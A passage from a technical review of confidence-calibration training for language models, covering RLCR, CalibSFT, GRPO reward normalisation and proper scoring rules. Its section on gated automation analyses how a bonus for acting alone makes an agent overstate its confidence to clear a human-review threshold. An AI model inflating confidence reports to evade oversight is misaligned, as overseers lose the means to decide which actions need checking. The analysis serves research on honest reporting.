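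*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the weight during training for a similar reason. It measures confidence by how many of the sampled answers agree, and it finds that accuracy can stagnate or fall when calibration is the only reward. When few answers are right, that reward favours varied, mostly wrong answers. The paper therefore gives calibration less weight than correctness at the start of training and more by the end. This schedule would not work for RLCR, because a Brier term with more weight than correctness restores the incentive to answer wrongly. The paper's calibration term is also linear in the measured confidence, like the absolute score, so it doesn't favour intermediate values either.

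Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, and their RLCR model averaged 65.3% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 64.2% for the correctness reward. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RLCR stayed within about two percentage points of the correctness reward on every dataset. But a reward can pass their test, and so have the right optimum, and still be hard to train on. The reward with w(t) = 1 is non-hackable, yet its accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

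### Starting habits of stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that a model writes, and most models start with a narrow range of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B answer each question in a large set of mathematics problems ten times. Each model almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high for wrong answers as well as right ones.

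This habit slows learning because the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it. Let π be the probability of writing a particular value, u its expected reward and J the average expected reward over all the values the model might write. The gradient for that value's logit is

π(u − J).

Suppose a model's belief is 0.4, and it writes "90%" with probability 0.99 and "40%" with probability 0.01. The expected Brier rewards are −0.49 for "90%" and −0.24 for "40%", so the average is −0.4875. The upward push on "40%" is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, 0.01 × 0.2475, or about 0.0025. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be 0.0625, about 25 times as strong. In practice, training uses only sampled responses, and a group of eight would include "40%" only about 8% of the time. The other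 groups would provide no evidence that a lower number would have received a higher reward.

RLCR training on Qwen3-8B followed this pattern. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the number of different confidence values the model wrote for each question stayed low. The model mostly shifted probability among a few common values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its confidence still didn't distinguish hard tests from easy ones very well. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence by only 9.7%.

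Damani and colleagues got much better results with Qwen2.5-7B than with Qwen3-8B, possibly because the Qwen2.5 model had only been pretrained. The Qwen3 model had already been through extensive post-training, which may have made its behavior harder to change. Ma and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-8B, found that RLCR pushed the model's stated confidence towards extreme values.

Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR to widen the range. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question. Each response's confidence target is the average of the share of the 50 responses that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate.

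In the raw data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never. CalibSFT therefore picks an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all of these responses, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones.

This stage alone doesn't produce honest reports, because it trains on the digits of the target with ordinary cross-entropy. A model that couldn't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would learn to write "80%" sometimes and "30%" other times, but never the 60% it should report. Because the model's reports vary, the Brier term in RLCR can then favour those closest to its belief.

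| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General questions: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 34.4% | 45.4% | 0.66 | 46.9% |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 14.2% | 46.4% | 0.61 | 25.5% |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 14.5% | 44.0% | 0.69 | 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 8.6% | 45.7% | 0.71 | 18.2% |

The combination of CalibSFT and RLCR had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on both groups of tests, and it was at least as accurate as RLCR alone. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE and raised AUROC when Wang, Luo and colleagues applied it before four other methods of training confidence, including the one from *Rewarding Doubt*. With RLCR, CalibSFT helped whether the model stated its confidence as a percentage, as a digit from 0 to 9 or as "low", "medium" or "high". The improvement on mathematics was largest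 with percentages in steps of one point, which let the model report a number close to its belief.

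## How reward normalisation in GRPO distorts a proper score

A strictly proper reward can still teach a model to exaggerate its confidence if the training algorithm rescales the reward. GRPO usually divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. When the outcome depends on chance, this division cancels the extra penalty that a proper score puts on confident errors. Damani and colleagues left the division out when they trained with RLCR.

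### From rewards to updates

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. The model samples a response and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes that response more or less likely. The direction and size of the change depend on the response's advantage, which is its expected reward minus the model's average reward on the same prompt.

The algorithm has to estimate the advantage, which can't be observed directly. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO do this by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt, while PPO trains a second network to predict rewards.

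| Algorithm | Estimated advantage of a response |
|---|---|
| PPO | its reward minus the second network's prediction |
| RLOO | its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in the group |
| GRPO | its reward minus the average reward of the whole group, divided by the group's standard deviation |

If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, it would be almost the same as RLOO. In a group of four, its advantage estimates would be exactly three quarters of RLOO's, which changes the size of each update but not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect because the standard deviation can depend on the outcome.

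### A report of 0.8 beats an honest 0.7

Suppose a model's belief that an event will happen is 0.7. In one group, half the reports are 0.7 and half are 0.8. All of them are scored against the same outcome because they concern the same event. The table gives their log scores.

| Outcome | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.8 | Lead of 0.8 | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (probability 0.7) | −0.357 | −0.223 | +0.134 | +2 |
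| Event does not happen (probability 0.3) | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.405 | −2 |
| Expected | | | −0.028 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the report of 0.8 gets a reward 0.028 lower on average than the other report, as it should under a proper score. When a group has two different rewards in equal numbers, its standard deviation is half the gap between them, so dividing by it makes the gap 2 whichever outcome occurs. The reward for reporting 0.8 is then higher by 2(0.7) − 2(0.3) = 0.8 on average.

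The log score discourages 0.8 because the loss when the event does not happen is three times the gain when it does. After the division, the loss and the gain are equal, so only how often each report earns the higher reward matters. The same holds for any two reports in equal numbers, and if the belief is above one half, the higher report earns the higher reward more often. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

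### Why the bias feeds on itself

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for larger groups. Let S(r, 1) be the reward for a report r if the event happens and S(r, 0) the reward if it does not. Over all the reports the model currently gives, these rewards have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. GRPO's expected estimate of the advantage is then about

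p(S(r, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(S(r, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

GRPO also adds a small constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Removing σ₁ and σ₀ gives the true advantage. The formula assumes a large group, but it is a reasonable approximation at common group sizes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) calculates that the standard deviation computed from a group is on average 3.5% too low with 8 samples and 1.7% too low with 16.

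The division acts like a class weight of w = σ₀/σ₁, so the odds of the best report are w times the odds of the belief. In the example, σ₀ is 0.203 and σ₁ is 0.067, so w is about 3 and the best report is 0.88 instead of 0.7.

Unlike an ordinary class weight, w changes as the model's reports change. Under any smooth, strictly proper score, a small change to a report near r alters the reward r/(1 − r) times as much when the event fails as when it happens. If the reports cluster around r, then w is about r/(1 − r), which is the odds of the report itself. So

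odds of the favoured report = odds of the belief × odds of the current reports.

When the model's belief is 0.7, training pulls a cluster of reports at 0.50 towards 0.70, which is correct. But it pulls a cluster at 0.70 towards 0.845, one at 0.845 towards 0.93, and one at 0.93 towards 0.97. For any belief above one half, the favoured report is higher than the current reports, so they keep rising until they reach the top of the scale. For any belief below one half, they fall to the bottom.

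Bereket and Leskovec saw this pattern in simulations with a true probability of 0.7. When the reports were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, GRPO's estimates were close to the true advantages. When the reports clustered around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher reports, and the overestimate was larger when they clustered near 1. Each simulated group contained 1,000 reports, so larger groups don't remove the bias.

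The simulations gave a similar result for the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec expect the same for strictly proper scores in general but leave the proof to others. The odds formula supports this expectation, at least for tightly clustered reports, because it doesn't depend on which smooth proper score is used as the reward.

### Artificial categories and real genes

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal "language model" that outputs a single token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The model saw only the category, so the honest report was the category's rate.

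They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of a large experiment. Researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. The model had to give the probability, as a percentage from 1 to 99, that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes that were not in the training data. In both tasks the reward was the log score.

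| Algorithm | Categories: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the first task, ordinary GRPO drove the report to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. These reports are on the correct side of one half 75% of the time, but their stated confidence is 99%, which accounts for the ECE of 0.239. Accuracy didn't fall because it depends only on which side of one half the report is on. But categories with rates of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same report.

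The gene result may make ordinary GRPO look somewhat worse than it would in practice. For the other three algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec tested the version of the model with the best validation reward, which came from step 180 in each case. They also tested GRPO at step 180 to see where it would end up, although its validation reward had begun to drop early in training. A developer watching that reward would probably have stopped training sooner.

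They also checked whether clipping contributes to the overconfidence. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far those updates can move each token's probability, which introduces its own bias. But in the first task, neither ten updates per batch nor a very tight clipping limit made much difference. ECE stayed at 0.239 for ordinary GRPO and never exceeded 0.008 for the other methods.

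### A replication with real forecasts

*AlphaBet* repeated the comparison on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searches news articles and then forecasts events from a prediction market. One pair of training runs used the Brier score as the reward, and another used the log score. Within each pair, the runs differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 3,188 forecasts, first with the division and then without it. The worst possible Brier score here is 2.

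| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 → 0.673 | −2.005 → −1.515 | 121 → 3 |
| Log | 0.779 → 0.687 | −2.127 → −1.542 | 10 → 13 |

The model's Brier score was 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible score, and they explain about half of the Brier gap in the first pair of runs but none of it in the second. Among forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still did significant harm, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The division damaged calibration much more than the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

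Many of these questions have more than two possible outcomes, and for those the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. *AlphaBet* proves that, in large groups, the favoured report is the belief in each outcome divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the rewards vary half as much under the first outcome as under the others, the favoured report is 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. If they vary twice as much, it is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which gives the second outcome the highest probability. In the actual runs, the forecasts became too extreme.

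### When responses do not share an outcome

These results are compatible with *SocialRL* (2026), which proves that as groups grow, GRPO's average update approaches the direction of the true policy gradient, so the division changes only the update's size. The proof assumes that the responses in a group, with their rewards, are independent samples. That assumption fails in the experiments above, because one random outcome determined the reward for the whole group.

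A model that answers a mathematics problem and states its confidence can be in either situation. If some of its responses are right and others wrong, GRPO divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation, so confident errors keep their extra penalty. This may be why Wang and colleagues could use RLCR's reward with ordinary GRPO, which includes this division, and still more than halve ECE on mathematics.

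But suppose a model never varies its answer to any problem of a certain kind, and 70% of those answers are right. The responses in each group are then all right or all wrong, so they get the same reward for correctness, and subtracting the average removes it. Only the Brier term is left, and the division distorts it just as it does for a random event. Such groups were probably common in Wang and colleagues' training, because Qwen3-8B solved many problems either every time or never, so their model's ECE might have fallen further without the division.

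With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division changes how much each question counts but not which answer is best. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, an improvement on a question that the model solves with probability q gets a weight of 1/√(q(1 − q)). This weight is 2 when q is 0.5 and about 10 when q is 0.01 or 0.99, so very hard and very easy questions count for more. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves out the division and weights all improvements equally.

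The division can also change what a model learns when the reward for one response depends on the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies one such reward, a bonus for giving varied answers. With groups of four, the division moved the predicted point at which training settles from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained Qwen3.5-9B settled at 0.695.

### Defaults in training software

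Some forecasting projects, including *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), now leave out the division by the group's standard deviation to keep the incentives of a proper score. Developers who rely on default settings may still be using it, since Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, a popular training library, listed it as the default in mid-2026. Setting `scale_rewards=False` turns it off. The size of the updates then depends on the raw scale of the rewards, so a developer may have to adjust the learning rate.

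TRL can also divide by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, which covers many questions. This should largely avoid the bias, because in a large batch one question's outcome barely affects the divisor.

Another TRL option, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, is riskier for confidence training than the default of adding them first. Suppose every response in a group states 60% confidence and half of them are right. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for the Brier term, so separate normalisation gives the Brier term five times the weight of correctness, above RLCR's limit of equal weight.

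Developers also have to turn the division off themselves in verl, the library that Bereket and Leskovec used for the gene task. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists the setting, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo: False`, among the changes that convert GRPO into Dr. GRPO. In the configuration table that inclusionAI publishes for a third library, AReaL, "GRPO" means taking both the average and the standard deviation at batch level, which AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms* defines as the whole global batch. Two developers who both train with "GRPO" and the same proper score can therefore give their models different incentives.

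## Confidence reports that decide whether the model may act

An AI agent's stated confidence can decide whether the agent acts alone or waits for a person. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a system that acts on every answer with a confidence above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The operator sets the threshold based on how accurate the automated answers must be. If training also rewards the agent for acting alone, part of its reward depends on getting above the threshold, so reporting its honest confidence no longer always maximizes its expected reward, even under a strictly proper score.

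Developers can create such a bonus without meaning to. In the model that Lovén and colleagues analyse, an agent earns the reward for a task only if the overseer approves its action.

### When overstating pays

Let t be the threshold, b the bonus for an approved action and w the weight of the Brier score. An agent whose belief p is below t has only two reports worth considering. The honest report gets the best expected score but no approval. A report of exactly t gets approval and lowers the expected score by w(t − p)². A report above t costs more and gains nothing extra, and a dishonest report below t costs something and gains nothing. Overstating therefore pays when

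b > w(t − p)².

With a belief of 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 and a weight of 1, any bonus above 0.04 is enough. The table gives the bonus needed for other beliefs, and for the log score with the same weight.

| Belief | Bonus needed, Brier score | Bonus needed, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.2231 |
| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.1046 |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0282 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 |
| 0.79 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

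However small the bonus, overstating confidence raises the model's expected reward when its belief is just below the threshold. Under the Brier score, this happens for beliefs less than √(b/w) below the threshold, where b is the bonus and w is the weight of the score, so a developer has to quadruple the weight to halve the range. The log score deters overstating more strongly, especially when the threshold is high. With a weight of 1, a threshold of 0.99 and a belief of 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 0.14 under the log score to make overstating worthwhile, but only 0.008 under the Brier score.

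The agent reports the threshold for every belief in this range. Suppose its beliefs are correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.04. If the agent reported honestly, it would act alone on 20% of tasks and succeed on 90% of those. With the bonus, it reports 0.8 whenever its belief is between 0.6 and 0.8. It then acts alone on 40% of tasks and succeeds on 80% of those, so its failure rate when acting alone doubles from 10% to 20%. On tasks where it reports exactly 0.8, it succeeds only 70% of the time.

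The optimal report also changes abruptly. For a belief of 0.6, it stays at 0.6 until the bonus reaches 0.04 and then jumps to 0.8, and no bonus makes an intermediate report optimal. A developer who tries a few small bonuses and sees no harm could still find that the next increase distorts the model's reports.

So far the bonus has not depended on whether the action succeeds. Suppose instead that acting alone earns 1 for a success and loses L for a failure. With L = 1, an agent with a belief of 0.6 expects to gain 0.2 by acting, which is more than the 0.04 it loses by overstating. With L = 4, it expects to lose 1 by acting, so it has no reason to seek approval. An L of 4 is the penalty t/(1 − t) at t = 0.8, which Kalai and colleagues use to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. With this penalty, the reward for acting is itself a proper score, and adding the Brier score makes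 the total strictly proper. Lovén and colleagues' model excludes this case because its reward for an approved action is never negative.

### Whether training finds the inflated report

Training may not reach the optimum when approval depends on a sharp threshold. If an agent always reports its honest probability of 0.6, moving to 0.62 lowers its score and brings no approval. The honest report is then a local optimum, and small adjustments won't move the agent away from it. If some of its sampled reports reach 0.8, the agent receives the bonus for them, and training makes them more common.

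Lovén and colleagues prove a version of this for the Brier score. If reports follow a symmetric bell-shaped curve centred on the model's belief, the average training step from honest reporting raises the reports, even when the bonus is too small to make overstating optimal. Without that symmetry, the first step can lower the reports instead. This happens for a range of bonuses in one of their examples, where the curve is centred on 0.2 and cut off at the ends of the scale.

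### Best action, honest report and full autonomy

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem concerns three goals for an agent: choosing the most useful action, reporting its exact chance of success, and always acting without permission. If some tasks have a best action whose chance of success is below the threshold, no agent can achieve all three. On such a task, an agent that chooses the best action and reports honestly will report a chance below the threshold, so it doesn't get approval.

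Any two of the goals are compatible when the threshold is sharp.

| Goals the agent meets | What it does on a task below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Best action and honest report | Asks for permission |
| Best action and full autonomy | Raises its report to the threshold |
| Honest report and full autonomy | Chooses a safer, less useful action |

The last pair also depends on the assumption that every task has some action safe enough to clear the threshold. For example, a coding agent might fix one function instead of rewriting the whole module. If no such action exists, the agent can only decline the task, and it loses full autonomy too.

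The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, that the overseer doesn't, and that calibration means reporting this chance honestly in every case. Under the ordinary definition, an agent that always reports its average success rate is also calibrated, so the conflict can disappear. For example, an agent that succeeds with probability 0.95 on half its tasks and 0.70 on the other half can choose the best action every time, report 0.825 and always clear a threshold of 0.8. The threshold is then useless because the overseer approves the 0.70 tasks too.

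The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and is less alarming than the word "impossibility" suggests. "Full autonomy" includes acting alone on the tasks that the overseer wants to review, so an honest agent that asks permission gives up nothing the overseer wanted it to have. If 30% of tasks are below the threshold, it acts alone on the other 70%. In practice, the training objective determines which of the three goals is sacrificed. A bonus for every approved action favours overstating confidence or, if the objective allows it, choosing a safer action. A large enough penalty for failed actions favours asking permission.

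### Adjusting the approval rule

An overseer who knows the bonus can allow for the exaggeration by raising the threshold. If the overseer wants to approve beliefs of at least 0.8, Lovén and colleagues show that the right threshold under the Brier score is

0.8 + √(b/w).

With a bonus of 0.01 and a weight of 1, the approval threshold is 0.9. Agents with beliefs from 0.8 to 0.9 all report 0.9 and get approval, while agents with lower beliefs report honestly and don't get it. The overseer makes the right decision every time, but a report of 0.9 could reflect any belief in that range.

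This works only for small bonuses. At a bonus of 0.04, the required threshold reaches 1, and with a larger bonus even a threshold of 1 lets through some beliefs that are too weak. The bonus also has to be the same for every task. If the threshold is 0.9 and one task has a bonus of 0.04, the agent will overstate any belief above 0.7 on that task.

Another option is to approve at random, with a probability that rises linearly with the reported confidence. This creates the same linear bonus as in the first worked example, so the shift in reports is invertible, but random approval is poor oversight. If the probability of approval equals the reported confidence and the bonus is 0.2, an agent with a belief of 0.6 reports 0.7 and so acts alone 70% of the time. Lovén and colleagues prove that no linear rule does as well as a raised threshold whenever such a threshold can separate the beliefs correctly.

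### Selecting the best of 32 answers

Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment that used the reward to choose among a model's sampled answers, without training the model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in programming. For each task they sampled up to 32 answers, checked which were right, and kept the answer with the highest total of Brier score and approval bonus. They tried six sample counts, six bonuses, three thresholds and five random seeds, for a total of 540 configurations.

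Verbalised confidence was unusable because, in an earlier run, the model stated complete confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest. The confidence report was therefore the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole answer.

Without a bonus, keeping the best of 32 answers cut the Brier error from about 0.55 for a single answer to 0.27. With a bonus four times the weight of the score, the error was 41% higher than without one. At a threshold of 0.7, the model's success rate on separate samples was too low to meet it on 72 of the 100 tasks. On these hard tasks, 66% of the selected reports were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Picking one of the 32 answers at random also gave 19%, so the selection rule caused the clustering.

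The direction of the two changes in error was certain in advance, because without a bonus the rule keeps the answer with the smallest error, and no other way of choosing from the same 32 answers could give a smaller one. Only the size of the changes is informative. The formula also implies the clustering, since when all the answers to a hard task are wrong and the bonus is large, the rule keeps the answer with the lowest report that still clears the threshold. The experiment does show that a real model's samples contain enough such answers for the effect to be large.

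When the selection rule instead always chose the more confident of two approved answers, the cluster above the threshold disappeared at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and the reports moved towards the top of the scale. An agent whose reward model also gives higher scores to confident wording might therefore report confidence well above the threshold instead of stopping at it.

Lovén and colleagues also tried a substitute for the Brier score that doesn't require the true outcome: −r(1 − r), the expected Brier score if the reported probability r were exactly right. It is highest at 0 and 1, so it rewards extreme reports whatever the model believes. The average selected report was 0.96 at every bonus, and at a threshold of 0.7 the Brier error was 0.60, compared with 0.27 to 0.37 when the rule used true outcomes.

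The main results held for Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although inflation rose less clearly with the bonus than it did for Qwen. All three models are small, and averaging over every token mixes confidence in the answer with confidence in its formatting and phrasing. Most importantly, selection doesn't change the model, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on this reward would learn to overstate. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a theoretical study of how people delegate to AI, points out that experiments on strategic misreporting also need to compare reports with what an optimally strategic agent would report in the same position. The condition b > w(t − p)² provides this benchmark for a simple approval threshold, and a training experiment could test it by varying the bonus.

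### Forecasters with a stake in the result

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before it arose for AI agents. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the hall is booked. A proper score alone doesn't stop the forecaster from reporting a probability above the mayor's threshold when they believe the probability is just below it.

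Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster compensation that cancels the stake. If a booking is worth 0.04 to the forecaster, the mayor pays the usual score plus 0.04 whenever the ceremony stays in the park. Apart from the score, the forecaster then gains 0.04 from either decision, so the report can change only the score. If the mayor knows the stake only roughly, some incentive to misreport remains, but Boutilier derives limits on its size. Those limits are tighter if the score is strongly curved near the threshold, because misreporting there then lowers the expected score more.

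If a developer sets the whole reward, compensating for the bonus for acting alone is the same as removing it. Compensation is more useful when the incentive to act alone comes from elsewhere, such as a reward model that gives higher scores to agents that don't interrupt, but the developer then has to estimate how large that incentive is.

A prize gives forecasters a similar stake in what they report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly and the better score wins, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which they expect 20% of the time. If they instead report more than 0.9, they can expect to win 80% of the time. In a real contest to predict college basketball games in 2017,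 the winner modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best. They instead choose the winner by a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their scores, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. The forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 0.95. However, the more accurate forecaster wins barely more often than the other. If there are many independent events, holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most makes the best forecaster nearly certain to win.

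A forecast can also change the event it predicts, as when a prediction of inflation leads people to spend sooner. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scores then reward manipulation. Suppose the true probability starts at 0.7 and moves a tenth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 0.725, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is more extreme. An expected penalty for failing an audit brings the best forecast closer to 0.7, though Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

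### When only the chosen action is tested

A forecaster with no stake in the decision can still have a reason to mislead when only the chosen action's outcome is observed. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The company pays an expert for improving these forecasts. The expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

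If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind. The expert then earns nothing, because it has not improved the wind forecast and its correction about solar is never tested. If the expert falsely claims that wind can't succeed, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for the correction. Othman and Sandholm had pointed out this flaw in 2010 and shown that no deterministic way of choosing the action makes honest forecasts strictly best.

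Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is again the expert's best strategy if every action has some chance of being chosen and the company divides the score by that chance. Suppose the company takes the better-looking action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. When it takes the unlikely action, it multiplies the expert's score by 20. Each forecast then counts once on average, whatever the expert says. The honest correction about solar earns 2/9 in expectation. Lying about wind no longer affects that payment, and it lowers the expert's expected score by 0.32 because it makes the wind forecast worse.

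They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will study everything only if any question might be marked and questions less likely to be marked count for more.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes take the action it believes is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but the payments then become more erratic, because the payment for an action taken with 1% probability must be multiplied by 100. Similarly, an overseer would have to let an AI agent carry out some low-confidence actions without review. If the agent has a 0.6 chance of success on such tasks and the overseer lets 5% of them through, 2% of the tasks end in an unreviewed failure. That may be tolerable for sorting emails but not for deleting records or moving money.

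Approval systems can often avoid this problem. If a reviewer checks every rejected answer, the developer knows whether it was correct and can score every report, as Lovén and colleagues assume. More generally, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring advice against an outcome that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows the advice. For a coding agent, this could mean running each proposed change in a test copy of the software.

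Randomising approval doesn't cancel a bonus for acting, either. If reports above the threshold get approval 95% of the time and reports below it 5% of the time, overstating still raises the expected bonus by 0.9b. For a belief of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, randomising raises the bonus needed to make overstating worthwhile only from 0.040 to 0.044. A developer could also divide the bonus by the probability of approval, but its expected value would then be the same for every report, so it would no longer reward autonomy.

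Competition can replace randomness in some cases. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a decision-maker can always take the best-looking action if at least two forecasters compete for scores that add up to zero. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easily predicted action, because the prediction becomes easier for the rival too. Competition wouldn't help with two copies of an agent that both earn a bonus for acting, since their rewards would no longer add up to zero.

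### Recommending an action and predicting its success

AI agents usually propose an action as well as a probability. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends one action and predicts its outcome, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the recommendation. If only the prediction is scored, using the Brier rule, the expert can score higher by recommending an action that is certain to fail than by recommending a better one whose outcome is less predictable. Under the same kind of scoring, a model can give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and score higher than it would for an honest attempt.

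Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the way to reward both parts honestly is to sell the expert shares in the result. Suppose each share pays 1 if the action succeeds, and the expert can buy shares at prices that rise steadily from 0 to 1. Buying every share priced below r costs r²/2 and returns r if the action succeeds, so the expected profit is

pr − r²/2.

This is largest at r = p, where it equals p²/2, so the expert also does best by recommending the action most likely to succeed. RLCR, a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, gives exactly twice this amount.

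The scheme has a limit when successes differ in value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which never rewards a bad recommendation can give a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but not the probabilities behind it. A 60% chance of saving ten hours and a certainty of saving six have the same expected value, but an overseer who requires an 80% chance of success would want to review the first and approve the second.

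## Training the confidence report separately from the answer

In most of the earlier cases, one reward trained everything the model wrote, so an incentive meant for the answer or the action also changed the reported probability. Several methods now use only a proper score to train the part that produces the report. That part can be anything from a few tokens at the end of a response to a second model.

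### Separate rewards within one response

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), a modified form of GRPO. For each training question, the model writes eight responses. Each contains reasoning, an answer, a special marker and then a confidence r between 0 and 1. The answer earns the usual correctness reward. The confidence earns

−|r − T|,

where the target T is halfway between the correctness of that answer (1 or 0) and the share of the eight answers that were right. DCPO normalises the two rewards separately within the group. It then applies a gradient mask: the answer's reward adjusts only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence's reward adjusts only the tokens after it.

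This penalty is the absolute score, which is improper when the target is a single outcome. It works better when the target is an average. The expected penalty is smallest when the model reports the median of the possible targets. Suppose the model believes each of its answers has a 0.7 chance of being right and can't tell which ones are. A single outcome is more likely to be 1 than 0, so its median is 1. The median share of right answers among eight is 6/8, and it approaches 0.7 in larger groups. With DCPO's mixed target, the best report is further from 0.7 than with the group average, because half of the target is a single outcome.

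| Target | Penalty | Best report for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| This answer's outcome | Absolute | 1 |
| Average of eight answers | Absolute | 0.75 |
| Half and half (DCPO) | Absolute | 0.81 |
| Half and half | Squared | 0.70 |

In very large groups, the best report under DCPO for a belief p would be (1 + p)/2 if p is above one half and p/2 if it is below. The belief could be recovered from the report, but neither formula gives a report between 0.25 and 0.75. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated reports assumes a strictly proper score, and the absolute penalty is not strictly proper.

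They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets. The table gives averages for stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
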